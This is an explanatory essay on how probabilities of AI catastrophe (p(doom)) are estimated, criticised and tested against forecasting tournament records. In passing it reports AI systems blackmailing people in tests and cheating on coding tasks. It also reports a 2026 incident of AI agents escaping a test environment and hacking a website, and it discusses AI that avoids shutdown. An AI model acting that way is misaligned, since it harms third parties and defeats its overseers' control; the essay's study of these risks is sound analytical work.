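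In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10 percent. The revision alone isn't a fault, because by the reasoning Gelman applied to election forecasts, a coherent forecaster at 5 percent can give up to a 50 percent chance of someday being at 10 percent. But Carlsmith's note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which steps changed. Someone who thinks recent advances in AI have made the first two steps certain, and who keeps his probabilities for the other four, would get 9.9 percent. A more serious weakness is that his original estimate, by his own account, moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood, which is not evidence about AI.

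### Lack of justification

Even if the steps are well chosen, someone can ask why the third one should get 40 percent. Carlsmith explains why the danger is real and why it might not arise, but nothing he says supports 40 percent over 30 or 50. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this problem affects every p(doom). In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask how readers would react if the two of them announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years. Readers would ask for the evidence, because stating a probability does not justify it.

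Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to persuade a doubter in three ways. One is to use past cases, but the estimate then depends on which cases the forecaster chooses, which is known as the reference class problem. A different choice might change an insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk by 20 percent. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

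The forecaster can also reason from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones should occur. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. Some researchers have tried something similar for AI, assuming it will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much weaker than those about asteroids. It also can't be used to estimate whether people would lose control of AI.

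That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, and they call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They agree with Scott Alexander that people can give probabilities to unique events. They object to governments using these figures, but not to researchers or companies doing so, because a government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly deprives people of benefits and owes them reasons they can examine.

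Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, made a less technical version of this complaint after Coxon resigned. The article praised Coxon for giving up shares in Anthropic but called the warning vague and unsupported, and asked for emails, screenshots and specific incidents. Such documents could show that a company had been careless. They would help readers assess some steps in an argument like Carlsmith's, especially the one about dangerous systems coming into use, but readers couldn't use them to determine whether the total probability should be 2 percent or 20 percent.

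Defenders can say that Narayanan and Kapoor set the standard too high. A forecaster with no suitable past cases and no complete theory may still have reasons for an estimate. Carlsmith published his at length, so people who disagree can say which step they reject. They can't check the exact figures, so the criticism is strong against anyone who insists on 5 percent rather than 3, and weaker against someone who says only that the risk is well above one in a thousand.

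A reader who commented on the essay objected that uncertainty is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They write that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, which is also a prediction about an event with no past cases. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether those policies should also be good ones if the risk is high.

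In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of proof falls on people with high estimates, because those people want governments to limit others' freedom. That is a reasonable rule about who must justify a restriction, but it doesn't make a low estimate better supported. A person who thinks the risk is high could also answer that companies are already imposing that risk on people who never agreed to it. Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that her figure was about a thousand times too high for that label, which would put the limit for optimism at around 0.015 percent. That limit is based on no more past cases than her figure is.

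### Whether evidence could bring people together

Some critics grant that people have reasons for their figures, but doubt that evidence will ever make the figures converge. They call a probability *canonical* if every reasonable scientific approach leads to roughly the same number once people have seen the data. The chance of an asteroid impact is canonical because each new observation of an asteroid's path narrows everyone's estimate. They argue that the probability of AI catastrophe isn't canonical, because people disagree about which causes are at work.

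Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent on one theory of AI and 1 percent on another. Ann is 80 percent confident of the first theory and Ben is 10 percent confident of it, so Ann's p(doom) is about 40 percent and Ben's is about 6 percent. If everything they observe is equally probable on both theories, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and their estimates will never get closer. Their estimates may even move apart if they interpret the same evidence differently. When a new AI system finds thousands of security flaws in software, for example, Ann may see a tool for attacking software and Ben a tool for protecting it.

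The same critics suggest that the two sides agree in advance on an event that would count as evidence and which theory it would favor. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that an AI system is three times as likely to steal a large sum of money within two years on the first theory as on the second. If this happens, Ann's p(doom) rises to 46 percent and Ben's to 13. After four independent observations of equal strength, Ann is at 50 percent and Ben is at 45. So the claim that evidence can't bring their estimates closer holds only while the theories make the same predictions, and people who study AI can look for places where the predictions differ. That claim also counts equally against Ben's 6 percent and Ann's 40, since each figure comes mostly from the theory that person started with.

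### The wrong kind of number

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. Lohn imagines that you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and asks how strongly you should expect a star on the next roll.

- You know of one star among the six sides, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6. Lohn calls this *belief*.
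- You know that two sides are blank, which leaves four that could have stars. The *plausibility* of a star is therefore 4/6.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so you might estimate the *probability* at 1/3.

The gap between belief and plausibility, here 3/6, measures your ignorance. If you saw every side of the die, all three numbers would be the same.

Lohn applies this to AI by dividing an expert's opinion into three parts that add up to 1: support for a catastrophe, support for no catastrophe, and ignorance. The probability is the first part divided by the sum of the first two. One expert who says 25 percent might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0. Another might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The second expert has almost no evidence either way, and considers a catastrophe 99.7 percent plausible, since plausibility is the support for a catastrophe plus ignorance.

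Two people can have the same belief in a catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. Lohn cites a study in which a group of skeptics put the risk at 0.1 percent and a group of worried experts put it at 25 percent. If both groups had a belief of 0.0005 in a catastrophe, the skeptics could reach their figure with a belief of 0.4995 against it, and the worried experts with 0.0015. They would then disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe. Nobody asked the two groups questions that would show whether this was so. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side.

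Those questions are useful, but the new numbers may not be an improvement. Lohn admits that experts would still be quantifying the unknowable. Methods for combining their answers can also give very different results. For example, two independent experts might assign beliefs of 0.15 and 0.20 to a catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined belief rises to 0.32. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, one standard method gives 0.042 and another gives 0.03.

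The die also shows why people still ask for a probability. Suppose someone offers you a ticket that pays a dollar if a star comes up. You should buy it for 10 cents and refuse it at 70, but belief and plausibility aren't enough to decide whether to buy it at 40. For that, you have to assume something about the unseen sides. If you think they have stars in the same proportion as the sides you have seen, the ticket is worth 33 cents. If you think each is equally likely to have a star or be blank, it is worth about 42. Governments face the same difficulty with AI, because they must eventually decide whether a policy is worth its cost.

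Under Lohn's measures, someone who knows very little about future AI must give catastrophe a high plausibility, so the measures don't favor the skeptics either. Lohn expects that such "alarmingly large" figures could lead to more aggressive policies.

### Unfalsifiability

The founders of the AI company Mechanize object to the theories behind the highest probabilities. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, respond to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems alien goals, and that a superintelligent system with such goals would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues don't demand a murderous superintelligence as evidence, but they think a credible theory should also make predictions about the weaker systems that already exist.

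Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AI systems have blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks and praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all these things, so the cases fit a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the good behavior millions of users see reveals little, because companies trained the systems to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office wants to poison everyone, when the cookies also fit the theory that the coworker is generous.

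If friendly behavior is equally probable whether or not AI systems have alien goals, its likelihood ratio is 1, and Yudkowsky and Soares can say that it is no evidence either way. But they can't then count unfriendly behavior as strong support for their theory that AI systems have alien goals. If unfriendly behavior is more probable on that theory, friendly behavior must be less probable, so every friendly system is at least slight evidence against it.

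Critics of the essay replied in comments on a copy posted to the Effective Altruism Forum. One wrote that a logical argument is a legitimate reason for concern, particularly if the dangerous behavior would appear only in systems capable enough to hide it. Another wished that Barnett and colleagues had answered the best version of the case, in which AI goals needn't be alien because a very powerful system with any goals that differ from ours would be dangerous. These replies explain why the evidence might be missing but don't supply any, so they support the claim that a catastrophe is possible better than they support a figure such as 99 percent.

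Barnett and colleagues also make forecasts that are hard to test. They expect AI to spend a long period strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over, which would give engineers time to correct mistakes. Forlini mentions a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's website. People who expect AI to have alien goals can call this a warning, while people who expect gradual correction can call it a manageable failure that engineers learn from. Because neither side had said beforehand how probable such an incident was, it can do little to settle their dispute.

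Unlike a theory, a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2036 can't be contradicted by an outcome, but the same is true of a 10 percent chance of rain. If humanity survives, this will favor a rival forecast of 0.001 percent by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. If the first forecast had been 99.99 percent, survival would favor the rival by about 10,000 to 1. The 0.001 percent forecast is the safest of the three, because only extinction could discredit it and nobody would be alive to point this out. Carlsmith chose 2070 as his deadline partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to see his claims "falsified or confirmed", and many people would be alive to observe several of his steps, such as a trillion dollars of damage.

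Two of the commenters tried to arrange a bet. An ordinary bet is worthless to someone who expects a catastrophe, because she could never spend her winnings. One of them therefore suggested borrowing $1,000 and repaying $2,000, adjusted for investment returns, in 2035 if the world still existed. A borrower who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a catastrophe will cancel her debt breaks even if she repays $1.11 for every dollar. But the other commenter guessed that there was a 25 percent chance of not getting the money back for more ordinary reasons, and a lender who thinks so needs at least $1.33. This borrower and lender can't agree on terms even if one puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent and the other at 0.001.

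### What a rough number adds

Carlsmith gives numbers because he thinks they communicate his opinion better than "significant risk" does and make disagreement more productive. "Worried" could mean a probability of 0.1 percent or 60 percent, which makes it as vague as the "fair chance" that President Kennedy heard about before the Bay of Pigs. Even a figure that could be wrong by a factor of three would distinguish between those probabilities.

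People may still misunderstand a stated probability. Axios observes that people inside an AI company may use 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders compare it to the risk of boarding a plane. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But this is a reason to state a range and explain it, since going back to words alone would remove the numbers and leave the fears vague.

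The other defence is that policy will depend on a guess whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a safety rule would reduce the chance of human extinction by a tenth, but the money it costs could save a million lives elsewhere. With about eight billion people alive, the rule saves more lives on average if the chance of extinction is above 0.125 percent. A government that thinks the rule would work as described but rejects it because of the cost is acting as though the chance is lower. Refusing to discuss numbers leaves this assumption in place and makes it harder to criticize.

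Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this kind of calculation worries them because, when billions of lives are at stake, even an invented 1 percent can justify drastic measures. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, which don't require agreement on a p(doom). But whether a ban on building more powerful AI is a good idea depends on the level of risk, so a government that has to accept or reject one must judge how likely catastrophe is.

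### Very low figures

A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay gave less than a 0.001 percent chance that a single being would come to dominate all others within ten years. When asked how anyone could be so confident, the commenter called this limit "just a guess" and added that people can be very unsure of a probability and still be sure that it is tiny, for example if it might lie anywhere between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰.

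This works only for someone who is almost certain that the range doesn't extend much higher. If there is a 1 percent chance that the right figure is 1 percent, that possibility alone contributes 0.01 percent, which is ten times the commenter's limit. A skeptic with good arguments that AI can't cause a catastrophe must also allow for the chance that those arguments are wrong. Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent has the same weakness. Someone who sees a 1 percent chance of being wrong about the danger, and who would put the risk at 50 percent in that case, can't consistently give an overall probability above 99.5 percent.

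Most detailed stories about the distant future don't come true, which is a good reason to start with a low probability and ask for strong arguments before raising it. Carlsmith shares this doubt about his own story, which he describes as "a very specific way things could go". But if one such story in a hundred comes true, the starting point is 1 percent, and a person who starts at 0.001 percent has to explain why this story is a thousand times less likely than the others.

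## What forecasting records show about estimates of AI catastrophe

Someone who can't decide from the arguments between a p(doom) of 0.001 percent and one of 10 percent might trust the forecaster with the better record on other questions. Testing whether that works requires people who have forecast both AI catastrophe and events that come sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, collected such forecasts from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. About half were *superforecasters*, people selected for their excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and most of the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or disease.

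The table gives the median estimates for AI from a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Extinction here includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

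The experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less.

Participants could earn money by persuading others, but four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been methodically weighing evidence. It is less puzzling if they were trying to support what they already thought, on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

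### The 38 settled questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were settled, four of them about AI. Three were about AI's scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each question, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the likelihood ratios calculated from these probabilities.

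| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio in favor of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four results were independent, together they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how fast AI was improving in general, so the combined evidence may be little stronger than a single ratio in the table.

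The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple prediction that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

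The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as the others.

This result makes a strong relationship unlikely. With 169 people, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.08, positive or negative, so a correlation of 0.4 would have stood out. But a weaker relationship could easily go undetected. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and low estimates of risk is 0.3, but luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in accuracy over these questions. The expected correlation between accuracy scores and low risk estimates would then be only 0.15, and a study of this size would fail to detect it about half the time.

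The mix of questions may also have hidden a relationship. Someone who expects the world to change slowly would tend to do well on hydrogen prices and badly on AI benchmarks, while someone who expects rapid change would tend to do the opposite. Their total scores could be the same even if one of them understood AI much better. Four closely related AI questions are too few to show which forecasters understand AI better.

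The check weakens one argument for the low estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, written before these results, Narayanan and Kapoor said that anyone who relies on such figures at all should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters have done better than domain experts in past research. In this tournament neither group did noticeably better than the other, so the results give no reason to switch to the experts' 3 percent.

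The superforecasters' mistakes about the speed of AI progress also can't explain most of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' estimate was therefore still six times as high, compared with about nine times without the assumption.

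*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, had similar results. In it, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Since they had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the difference between them. Both groups also expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. By May 8, one model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

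Yet about 70 percent of the superforecasters expected AI to have a good effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of the experts. This shows that people can raise their estimate of AI's power without becoming more pessimistic than others about its effects, although the survey had no question about p(doom).

### A forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long record couldn't expose a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability, and the second does too, except that she says 1 percent whenever it is lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor say we would need about 100 million forecasts with the log score, or a trillion with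 the Brier score, for a 95 percent chance that the first forecaster has the better score.

The numbers are so large because the cautious forecaster loses very little. When an event has a true probability *p* below 1 percent, her expected Brier score is worse by (0.01 − *p*)². Only one event in a hundred is that improbable, so her average loss over all events is 0.01³/3, or about 0.0000003. Her average loss under the log score is about 0.01²/4, or 0.000025. By comparison, luck changes a single Brier score by about 0.2 and a single log score by about 0.5.

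Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are rough orders of magnitude. A fuller calculation gives about 2 billion forecasts per forecaster for the log score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. But these figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, which tournaments can easily avoid. When the questions differ, one forecaster may get a luckier set, and it takes an enormous number of questions for that luck to even out.

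If both forecasters answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99 percent of them, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison. The number of questions needed then falls to roughly 100,000 for either score. About 1,000 of these concern events with a true probability below 1 percent, averaging half a percent. About 5 of those events will happen, while the cautious forecaster would expect 10. With far fewer questions, we couldn't reliably tell these two rates apart.

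No tournament will ask 100,000 questions either, but a tester could leave out the 99,000 on which the two forecasters agree, since those don't help to distinguish them. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a dispute in which one person says 1 percent and another says one in a million. Suppose these two gave the same estimates for each of 300 independent events, and none of the events happened. That outcome would have about a 5 percent chance if 1 percent were right for each event, and would be nearly certain if one in a million were right, so the record would favor the lower figure by about 20 to 1.

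Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling such overestimates "simply empirically undetectable", since large ones can be detected with a few hundred well-chosen questions. Smaller probabilities require more questions, and it takes about 3,000 to expose a forecaster who says 0.1 percent when the right figure is practically zero. The harder problem is that the questions would have to be about events like coups in stable countries or sudden bank failures, and someone who exaggerates those risks may not be exaggerating the risk from AI.

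Narayanan and Kapoor also think the log score pushes estimates up. A forecaster who says 0 percent gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, so they say someone with a range of estimates should report the higher end. They give a better answer in a footnote, where they say she should report the average. If she thinks 0.01 percent and 1 percent are equally likely to be right, she expects the best score from reporting 0.505 percent. That is about fifty times her lower figure, but it isn't an exaggeration, because her own opinions imply it.

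The wording of a question may distort answers more than the score does. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the general public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, who had thought more about the subject or were used to probabilities. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

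### When nobody is left to keep score

The infinite penalty that worries Narayanan and Kapoor could never be imposed for a forecast of human extinction, because no one would be left to score it. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.1 in extinction by 2100 and reports *q*. If people survive, her Brier score is *q*², and if they don't, she gets no score and so no penalty. Her expected penalty is therefore 0.9*q*², which is lowest when she reports 0 rather than her actual credence. The Brier score is no longer strictly proper here, because it can't penalize a low forecast when the event happens. The same is true of the log score.

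Extinction by 2100 would favor the experts' estimate of 3 percent over the superforecasters' 0.38 percent by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be left to observe it. Survival would favor the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1.

Survival is stronger evidence against higher estimates, especially if people keep repeating them. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of extinction in each of five successive decades, another says practically zero each time, and humanity survives them all. The evidence then favors the second forecaster by 1.7 to 1, and they deserve that much credit. But they would score better whether the danger was negligible or humanity was lucky, so we can't tell from their scores which was the case.

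Asking about smaller catastrophes avoids this problem. If AI killed a tenth of humanity, survivors could compare the forecasts, and the outcome would favor the experts' 12 percent over the superforecasters' 2.13 percent by a ratio of 5.6 to 1. If no such catastrophe happened, people might still have to wait until 2100 to be sure.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the aim of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, partly because feedback is slow. The 2022 tournament therefore used *reciprocal scoring* for deadlines after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts. They scored better when their predictions were closer to what those groups actually forecast, and the organizers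 could calculate the scores without waiting for the outcome.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers. If everyone else is trying hard to find the right answer, the best way to predict their answers is supposed to be to look for the right one yourself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method has worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies.

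Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers can't correct a bias they all share. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.1 percent risk of extinction but all the participants believe it is 3 percent. Those who predict that the others will say 3 percent get perfect scores, so even someone who notices the mistake will predict 3 percent if she wants a good score. The same would happen if the evidence supported 30 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that participants in a future tournament could save themselves work by starting from the medians of the last one. The participants' answers would then agree more closely without anyone having learned anything about AI.

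In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk from AI. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all AI experts.

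These results would support the lower figures if people who are better at predicting others' forecasts were also better at predicting the distant future, but nobody has shown that they are. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, who form a small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another. The two groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well.

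Another, simpler explanation is that people often assume others think as they do. Anyone whose estimate is far from the crowd's will therefore tend to predict the crowd's estimate badly, even if her own is better. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Misjudging other people's opinions in this way is little evidence that they were wrong about AI.

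### Nearer events that the two sides predict differently

The best remaining test is to find events whose outcomes will be known while people can still compare forecasts. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for such events in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI spent eight weeks debating the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The skeptics' median went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the worried group's from 25 to 20 percent, although each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

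Participants also gave probabilities for more than thirty nearer-term events and said how each would change their estimate of the risk. The table shows the medians for five of these events.

| Event by 2030 | Probability: worried group | Probability: skeptics | Worried group's p(doom) if it happens / if not | Skeptics' p(doom) if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
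| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system that has sought power | 30% | 5% | 30% / 18% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own p(doom) | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The United States requires testing of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

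If evaluators reach the conclusion in the first row by the end of 2030, this would favor the worried group's forecast over the skeptics' by 25 to 1. If they don't, it would favor the skeptics' forecast by 1.3 to 1. The 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment wouldn't be enough by itself for that conclusion, because the evaluators must find all three abilities.

A question that tests forecasters well may still reveal little about the accuracy of their p(doom). The testing requirement separates the groups well, since it favors the worried group by 8 to 1 if it happens and the skeptics by 4.5 to 1 if it doesn't. But neither group's median estimate of catastrophe depends on it, so the result would mainly show which group better understands American politics. Many measures of AI progress don't separate the groups. The two groups gave similar probabilities for a milestone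 in AI coding (65 percent for the worried group and 70 percent for the skeptics), and the skeptics thought AI was more likely to solve new mathematical problems (20 percent against 10 percent).

Even the events that matter to both sides would leave them far apart. If evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the skeptics would raise their estimate tenfold, but only to 1 percent. Many of them thought that killing everyone would be very difficult even for a capable AI, and finding those abilities wouldn't settle whether they were right. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether one of the most informative events had happened would, on average, reduce a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

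Part of the reason is that a skeptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, and whose probabilities are consistent, can't expect more than a 10 percent chance that her estimate will ever reach 1 percent. So no nearer-term event that she considers likely can raise her estimate very much. Several surprising events together might raise it more, but the participants didn't say how they would respond to combinations.

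The groups' longer-range forecasts differ mainly in timing. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. If it happens by 2045, the skeptics' median date will have been four centuries too late, and people will be able to see the error if they survive the change.
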